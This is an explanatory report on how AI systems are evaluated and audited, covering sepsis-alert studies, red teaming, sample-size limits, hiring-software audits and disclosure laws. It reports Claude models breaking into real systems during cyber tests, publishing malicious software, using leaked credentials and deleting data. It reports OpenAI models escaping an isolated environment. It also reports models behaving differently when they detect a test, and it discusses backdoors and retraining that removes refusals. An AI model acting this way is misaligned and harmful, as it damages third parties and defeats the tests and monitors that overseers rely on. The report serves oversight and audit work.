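| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The Michigan and Oregon figures come from specialist referral centres, where sepsis more often begins during a long and complicated stay and is harder to predict. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more patients than Emory does. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back, because Epic says the scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

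As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. Many patients were therefore still being monitored with the model that the Michigan study had criticised four years earlier.

### Running it silently

In a silent run, the system scores real patients as they arrive, but the staff don't see the scores. The hospital learns whether the data reaches the model in time and how many alerts its nurses would have received. If the system is bad, the hospital can find out before it affects any patient's care.

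Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a silent run of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston. They scored the model at both the patient level and the prediction level, using data from 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis.

The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed it, the highest from the whole stay. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 by this method. But a nurse gets alerts at particular moments and has to decide whether to act on each one, so the researchers also tested the model hour by hour. They took the highest score from the last two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC was then 0.62, and there were about 24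 false alerts for every true one.

These hospitals used the version Epic ships, without local retraining, and Tuttle and colleagues expect retraining would help. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored each prediction separately, with somewhat different methods, and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Even so, a hospital comparing two products should check that both vendors used the same scoring method, since changing the method moved this model's result from excellent to poor on the same patients.

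The two teams also differ on muting alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a patient after one has fired, so that staff have fewer to handle. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Many alerts in the first hours after admission are false alarms, and the mute they trigger then hides later alerts, when the patient is actually getting worse. Muting reduces the number of alerts, but a hospital should test its own muting rule in the silent run before relying on it.

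A clean measurement is much harder to get once the alerts are live. Doctors who see an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the standard research definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection, so an alert can contribute to the evidence that it was correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. They would have preferred to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived.

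A silent run can't show what people would do with the scores. They may ignore an accurate alert, or follow a wrong one.

### Comparing people with and without it

A controlled trial tests a system by randomly assigning patients, wards or staff to groups with or without it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that in banking and medicine a good prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision, and that making a prediction can change the outcome. He called for randomised trials lasting years.

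An accurate alert can fail to help patients, and a mediocre one may still help if it prompts a pharmacist to look at a patient sooner. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues reported from a randomised project in an emergency department that showing a sepsis warning to doctors and pharmacists sped up antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to test whether Epic's second version saves lives.

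Finding out whether a sepsis alert saves lives would take a very large trial. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients die and a good alert would cut that to 9%. A trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four health systems in the 2026 study together recorded 7,401 sepsis cases. Trials therefore tend to measure something quicker, such as the time to the first dose of antibiotics, and readers have to assume that improving it reduces deaths.

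Public agencies are under pressure to test this way too. In November 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, a brief by Sutton, Lummis and Ho for agencies considering AI tools in high-stakes public services. Ho, Martin and Tagal make the longer legal case in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026). They argue that fixed question sets and in-house demonstrations reveal little about how a system performs in the real world, and they want pilots and randomised trials, with quality checks that continue afterwards.

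Some agencies have started testing AI tools with the staff who use them. In Los Angeles, evaluators gave caseworkers a chatbot that explains the rules of benefit programmes such as Medicaid. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a randomised trial found that it improved their accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. A 14-week pilot then showed that staff tended to use it less over time, which matters to anyone paying for the tool and would not have shown up in a test of the chatbot alone. In Colorado, Magesh, Martin and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a tool for staff who decide unemployment claims. They report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) that it may reduce differences between adjudicators. For claimants whose benefits depend on which adjudicator handles their case, that could be worth as much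 as a gain in average accuracy. It could also mean that everyone makes the same mistake, so the agency has to check quality as well as agreement.

### Trying to make it fail

Trials measure how well a system performs on ordinary cases. In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, testers look for cases where it fails. To test a sepsis alert, they might enter a temperature in the wrong units or delete the laboratory results. To test a chatbot, they try to coax it into giving dangerous advice.

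Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, is the quickest way to find serious failures, because a single successful attempt shows that a failure is possible. If testers find no failures, that proves little, since they may not have been imaginative enough. Red teaming also doesn't measure how often a system will fail in ordinary use. If testers break a chatbot with 40 of 1,000 hostile prompts, that doesn't mean it will fail 4% of its users, because the testers chose those prompts to provoke failures. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the National Academies workshop that red teaming helps to narrow the gap between controlled safety tests and behaviour in use, as long as the testers state their assumptions. She also warned that testing on scenarios written by a model can create a false sense of security.

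### How many clean results are enough

Suppose a hospital tests a system on a random sample of n cases and sees no serious failure at all. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean result became a real surprise, with less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

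n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a hospital that checks 300 discharge letters and finds no dangerous errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. If it sends 30,000 letters a year, it could still send almost 300 dangerous ones.

For rare disasters the numbers become absurd. In a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that a car does better, its maker needs

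3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. A company can go faster by putting thousands of cars on the road, but then the public is taking part in the test.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same and that the cases are independent. Strictly speaking, the count of test cases restarts at zero after a major software update. A thousand test letters built from ten templates should count as much closer to ten cases than to a thousand. The sample also has to come from the same population as the cases the system will later handle, so distribution shift is a problem here too.

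### Whether results carry over without a theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think this last assumption makes such testing unworkable for deep learning, AI built on large neural networks. They argue that safety tests work for cars and drugs because a causal theory links the test to what happens afterwards. Force equals mass times acceleration, so if a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can infer it will also do so at 30. Drug trials recruit patients by weight, among other traits, because pharmacology gives reasons to think weight affects the dose.

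No such theory exists for a neural network, because nobody knows which correlations it relies on. Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Suppose every dangerous request in a regulator's test happens to contain the word "help". A model could pass by refusing any request with "help" in it, yet still answer a child who asks how to build a bomb without using that word. Researchers have found real models relying on similar shortcuts. One learned to treat any text containing the word "cat" as contradicting whatever it was compared with.

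Stanovsky and colleagues accept that drugs also have unexplained side effects, but they argue that scientists can revise pharmacological theory after a surprise, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. They also argue that if regulators tested models on requests collected from real users, developers would keep adjusting their models until they passed and would end up fitting the quirks of the test. They conclude that a person should have to approve every output in a high-risk use, however well the model scores, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels like those on cigarettes.

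Supporters of large trials don't need a causal theory, and they have the stronger argument when a system's use is narrow and fixed. Alex John London, one of these supporters, notes that doctors have prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing why they worked. A pollster can likewise estimate an election result from a random sample without knowing why anyone votes as they do. If a hospital freezes a sepsis model and tests it on the next 50,000 patients, the error rate will carry over to later patients as long as they resemble the earlier ones, even if the model relies on a correlation that makes no medical sense. Developers can't tune a model to patients who haven't arrived yet, so the objection that they fit models to the test doesn't apply to a trial run once on new patients. Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they write that we "cannot be certain about it to any extent".

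The history of Epic's alert doesn't fit their account very well either. They count linear regression among the interpretable models. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, a closely related method that adds up weighted inputs much as a points score does, yet its developer's results didn't carry over to Michigan. The second version combines many decision trees and is far harder to read, but it did better everywhere. Neither version is a deep network, so this doesn't refute their account. Still, a readable formula clearly doesn't supply the causal theory they want, and the hospitals learned what they needed by testing on their own patients with a sensible definition of sepsis.

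Their objection does mean that no trial's results stay valid indefinitely. The silly correlation works until the hospital buys new scanners or changes how it bills, and because nobody knows what the model relies on, nobody can predict which change will make it fail. The objection is stronger still for a system like the toy, because there is no fixed population of things children might say to it from which a regulator could draw a random sample.

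### Testing a model with many uses

General-purpose models fully share this problem, and their abilities are also uneven in ways that people find hard to predict. Someone who can explain a drug interaction clearly can usually spot one in a patient's notes, because people tend to learn the two skills together. A language model may explain the interaction very well but fail to spot it in the notes, or manage both only until the notes get longer. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a similar one, as management consultants in Dell'Acqua's experiment found when they relied on AI for a problem it was poorly suited to.

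Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that let developers compare models easily. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) examined more than 1,300 benchmark papers for benchmarks suited to government work. These had to test a whole process, use realistic tasks, be specific to the public sector, and report measures that public bodies care about, and the paper found none that met all four criteria.

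A benchmark can still help a buyer who checks what it shows. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what the vendor claims, what the vendor tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Suppose a vendor offers a chatbot to rank emergency patients and cites its score on a medical licensing exam. The exam questions include every relevant fact, but a frightened patient may leave some out and give others in a confusing order. The score supports a claim about medical knowledge, but the hospital would need a silent run in its own emergency department to support the claim about ranking patients.

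Unlike a sepsis alert, a capable language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Test scenarios tend to be neater than real work, and models are trained on a great deal of writing about how researchers test them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help, because the rule of three assumes that the test cases and the real ones come from the same population, which isn't true if the model can tell them apart.

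A model can also behave worse in a test because it believes its surroundings are fake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests. It recreated the worst incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

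That could mean they would hold back in the real world, but the newer models' statements offer little reassurance. Mythos 5 had also written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results apply outside simulations, and it calls the design of tests that represent real use an open research problem.

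### When the test itself does damage

The incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. Developers run these exercises to learn how dangerous a model could be if someone misused it, and they switch off some of its normal safeguards to measure this accurately. In four cases, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

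Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

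Anthropic's routine tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that couldn't be solved within its bounds. Such gaps are the usual weakness of adversarial testing, and Anthropic expects that others remain. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to models that believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that what Claude wrote didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. One of the company's automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, made the same mistake when Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 record, concluding from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

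The problem affected more than one company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Those models had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

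Tests of this kind therefore need containment. Before the model starts, someone has to check from inside the test environment that it is offline, because telling the model so does not disconnect it. Anthropic now requires its partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also uses monitors that can block an action as it happens, and these reliably caught the recorded behaviour in the company's tests.

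Hospitals that test AI agents able to order drugs or message patients should do so on a copy of the records system filled with invented patients. Before the test, someone should place a fake order and confirm that it doesn't reach the pharmacy.

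## Independent audits and how much access auditors need

A developer or hospital that tests its own system can choose an easy test or hide a bad result. An outside auditor makes both harder. Few people in this debate oppose audits outright. The disagreements are about how much of a system's inner workings an auditor needs to see and how independent an auditor can be of the company paying for the audit. New York City began enforcing a law on audits of hiring software in 2023, and most of the evidence so far on how it works in practice is discouraging.

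### What an auditor does

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants get an interview, and hires an auditor to check it for bias. They first have to agree on what would count as a failure. American auditors often use the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group selected

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which hiring software advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and an employer can satisfy it and still break the law.

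Next the auditor needs access to the applicants' records and the software's decisions about them. Getting this access can be the hardest step, since most employers lease their software and the vendor keeps the model and its training data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with New York's law and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

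The test is simple arithmetic, but the auditor has to make choices that can change the result. Suppose 42 of the 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84, which is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and four of them advanced. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 46 out of 120, or 38%, and the ratio would drop to 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often put the tools in New York's published audits below the threshold.

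The measure may also not match how the employer uses the tool. When software gives each applicant a score, New York's rules have auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a perfect 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 100 scorers might still choose 70 men and 30 women, a ratio of 0.43.

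The auditor's report should disclose these choices and anything the auditor couldn't examine. Someone then has to fix the problems, and the auditor has to check the fixes. New York's law doesn't require this follow-up. It sets no minimum ratio, and under this law an employer can keep using a tool that does badly as long as it publishes the result.

### A model, a use or a company

An audit can examine a model, how it is used, or a company's procedures. An audit of a sepsis model tests it on a standard set of records. An audit of its use checks how the alert performs on a particular hospital's patients and what the nurses do when it fires. An audit of a company checks, for example, whether it runs the tests it has promised and who has the power to stop a release.

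Passing one kind of audit is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. A sound model can fail on a ward with unusual patients, and a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad model because the procedures were poor.

Readers can easily mistake one kind of audit for another. New York makes each employer responsible for an audit, but lets employers pool their data with other customers of the same vendor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) collected audit reports from 18 employers for *Null Compliance* and found only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. An applicant who reads such a report learns how the software treats applicants in general, but little about the employer she wants to work for.

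### How far inside the auditor should look

By early 2024, outside auditors of the leading general-purpose models had mostly just sent them questions and studied the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more. They distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
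|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input she chooses | Run test sets and attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | The parameters, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Automate attacks, study the internals, look for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Check how the developer built and tested the model |

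Auditors who can only query a model can test only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor by tampering with a model's training so that it behaves well until a user types a particular phrase. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and an auditor sending 1,000 queries a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

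Auditors can search for failures more efficiently when they have access to a model's internals, known as white-box access. For a model that classifies images, an auditor can compute the gradient, which shows how to shift every pixel to make a wrong answer more likely, in a single calculation. Without that access, the simplest way to estimate the gradient is to change one number in the image at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this takes about 150,000 queries per step. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but similar methods exist. They find strings of apparent gibberish that cause failures and that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

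An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities the developer has suppressed. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. An auditor who can only ask questions sees the model refuse and can't tell whether it can't answer or has only been trained not to. The difference matters a great deal if anyone outside the company can retrain or steal the model.

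Casper and colleagues are less persuasive about interpreting the model's internals. Their example is an auditor checking whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. They suggest that if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against tailoring than a set of sample conversations. They are right, but a capable model almost certainly encodes such an obvious trait, and finding it wouldn't show that the answers depend on it. Basu and colleagues had much the same problem with the hazard signals they found inside Qwen.

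For narrow models, documents may help an auditor more than access to parameters. An auditor could have found the flaws in Epic's first sepsis alert from a list of its inputs and Epic's definition of sepsis, without white-box access. Documents and data matter for general-purpose models too. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who examined widely used training data and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

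*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, though only as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that auditors can use the same methods on any model, that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves, and that developers face less risk than with deeper access. This defence is fair, but the results are faithful only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

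In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was probably right about source code, since the code that runs a neural network reveals very little about what the network has learned. But Google's argument doesn't address access to the trained model, which is what auditors mostly want so they can experiment on it.

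Events in 2026 strengthened the case for deeper access. Anthropic found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity that the model recognized it was being tested, which an auditor reading only the model's output would probably have missed. An outsider also could not have discovered the Claude models' attacks on real systems by querying the models, because the evidence was in Anthropic's test records. Anthropic was investigating itself in both cases. An outside auditor would have depended on the company to keep the records and grant access.

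Legislators can match an auditor's level of access to the claim being audited. An auditor checking an employer's selection rates needs complete records of its applicants but doesn't need white-box access. A developer that wants to claim its model can't help someone build a weapon should have to let the auditor retrain the model and try to get that help from it. Every audit report has to state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues argue, because nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing that.

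### Protecting the model from the auditor

Developers worry that auditors will leak the model or the methods behind it. A rival could profit from the trade secrets, and a criminal could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. Casper and colleagues propose several compromises, some borrowed from other industries.

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their programs on it remotely, so that they get results but can't copy the parameters directly. Or the developer can give auditors a mock model for writing and debugging their tests, then run the finished tests on the real one. With either method, some results can still reveal the parameters indirectly. If a unit in the network adds up ten weighted inputs, anyone who sees ten suitably different sets of inputs and the ten sums can solve for the ten weights. Developers will therefore have to refuse some requests,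 and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about them.

Auditors can get full access by working in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and legal penalties would add protection against leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely to leak its secrets than its auditors are, since rivals regularly try to recruit employees. This is a good response to concerns about trade secrets but a weaker one to concerns about theft, because each extra person with access is another target for thieves. Having auditors work on site limits that risk and seems worth the inconvenience for the most capable models. The risk is small for a credit-scoring model, since the auditor can examine it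 on the bank's own computer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under New York's law, the employer picks and pays the auditor, so an employer that finds one auditor too strict may hire a more lenient one next time.

Environmental regulators have dealt with conflicts of interest in auditing for longer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, had them paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

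The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Emissions from a chimney are also easier to recheck than the findings of an AI audit. The experiment is still the best evidence available on who should hire the auditor. A legislature could copy the arrangement by requiring developers to pay into a fund and having the regulator assign the auditors.

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit AI systems. American accountants who audit public companies must register with an oversight board and follow its standards. AI auditors have some voluntary accreditation but nothing comparable. New York's law describes an independent auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the product or the employer's results, which is a broad definition. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor and identified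 four roles that auditors were playing, each with its own services.

Another choice is who sees the audit report. Publishing it lets other experts check the auditor's work and lets the people affected use the findings, but it also gives the company a reason to suppress a bad result.

### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The audit must be repeated every year, cover sex, race and ethnicity, and come with a public summary of the results. Disability and age are outside the audit's scope.

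The city's definition of a covered tool has a large gap. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test, so two employers can use the same product and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

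In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites for the audits as a diligent job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply to it, or might have commissioned an audit without publishing it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

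Later counts also found few audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't measure lawbreaking. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the interview study by Groves and colleagues, could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

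The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, nine fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors also said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas and didn't answer when they asked about it.

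An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures as evidence could cost far more. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, which applicants can't make if they don't know the software exists.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring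 software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department hadn't consulted the city's own technology office about possible violations, so part of the failure came from not using expertise the city already had. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city to comply, so the law changed some behaviour, though not necessarily for the better.

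Most of these failures have fairly simple remedies. A legislature could require every employer that uses screening software to register it, however much weight the employer gives the score, so that a missing audit would be evidence of noncompliance. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format, partly because employers kept replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. Auditors could send each report directly to the regulator, which would stop employers from hiding bad results. Requiring employers to act on those results is politically harder, but without that requirement applicants have to read tables of impact ratios to protect themselves.

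### The White House accord and Illinois

The newest American audit commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The heads of six companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The outside audit mainly covers the company's procedures. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

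On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House, as quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to setting minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The order is also odd, since the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check.

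The companies choose the auditors themselves, and the reports go to a committee of their own boards. As Mascellino describes the four layers, none includes giving a copy to a regulator or the public. Keeping the reports internal removes the incentive companies have in New York to hide bad results from potential litigants, but outsiders will have to take the companies' word for what the auditors found.

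*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the state's new law is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A legal duty is a clear improvement on a pledge, but the first audits are more than a year away, and models are changing quickly.

Some auditors complain that nobody has settled what these audits should involve. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent review of auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026),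 another auditor also asks for rules, arguing that they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and strict entry requirements would suit firms that already meet them. That is a reason to be wary of the rules they propose, but their complaint is sound, and New York's experience with a loosely defined "independent auditor" supports it. New York also gave auditors an exact formula to apply, but the law still failed because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, a problem that standards for auditors would not have fixed.

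The accord's auditors could do useful work before anyone agrees on a full standard. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways, and several signatories have records of models doing so. An auditor could replay those episodes in an isolated copy of the test environment, with the company's monitors running, and report how many the monitors stopped. This would require the records and the monitors as well as the model, and the companies have not said whether they will provide them.

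## Disclosure to regulators, users and the people affected

An auditor's report helps only the people who have access to it. Disclosure rules apply whether or not anyone has audited the system, and legislators like them because they cost little and don't seem to require much prior understanding of the system. But researchers, hospitals and borrowers who are owed a letter from the bank that rejected them need different information, so a document written for one group may be useless to another.

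### Model cards and system cards

Much of the public information about AI models comes in model cards, a format that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, which uses its makers advise against, what data they used, and how often it makes mistakes, both overall and for different groups of people. One of the paper's sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

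A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. Leading developers publish one with most major releases, and some cards are more than 200 pages long. The cards typically describe what the model can do, how it behaved when testers tried to provoke it, and why the developer thinks it is safe enough to release.

Where no law requires disclosure, developers can choose what to leave out. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in 2024 and found that the section on training was filled in most consistently. The sections on evaluation and limitations, which a hospital would want to read first, were filled in much less often.

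The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on how much they disclose about a flagship model. In the December 2025 edition they averaged 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers had added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything the index asks about and remain commercially viable. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Stanford HAI's article of the same title reports that they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

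Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies that sell to other businesses disclose considerably more than others do. This is presumably because their customers ask for it. The biggest developers rank in the middle, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. The index team had to compile the reports on six of the 13 companies itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. A high score means only that a company has disclosed a lot, and some of what it disclosed may be alarming.

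Konrad and colleagues want model cards to report how well people can check and control a system, alongside its test scores. They suggest measures such as the share of real queries that fall within the approved purpose and the time it takes to answer an appeal. These figures would be useful, but a developer can't include them on a card written before release. The hospital or bank using the system would have to publish them.

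### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of this voluntary practice mandatory for developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish two kinds of document.

The first is a safety framework, a standing account of how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover several topics, including how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and decides whether its precautions are good enough for a release (Mayer Brown, 2025). The second is a transparency report on each new frontier model. Developers don't have to repeat required information that is already in a model card or system card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

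A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule matters because a safety promise means little if the company can change it without telling anyone. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure how much developers change their frameworks without disclosing it.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with a third in Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

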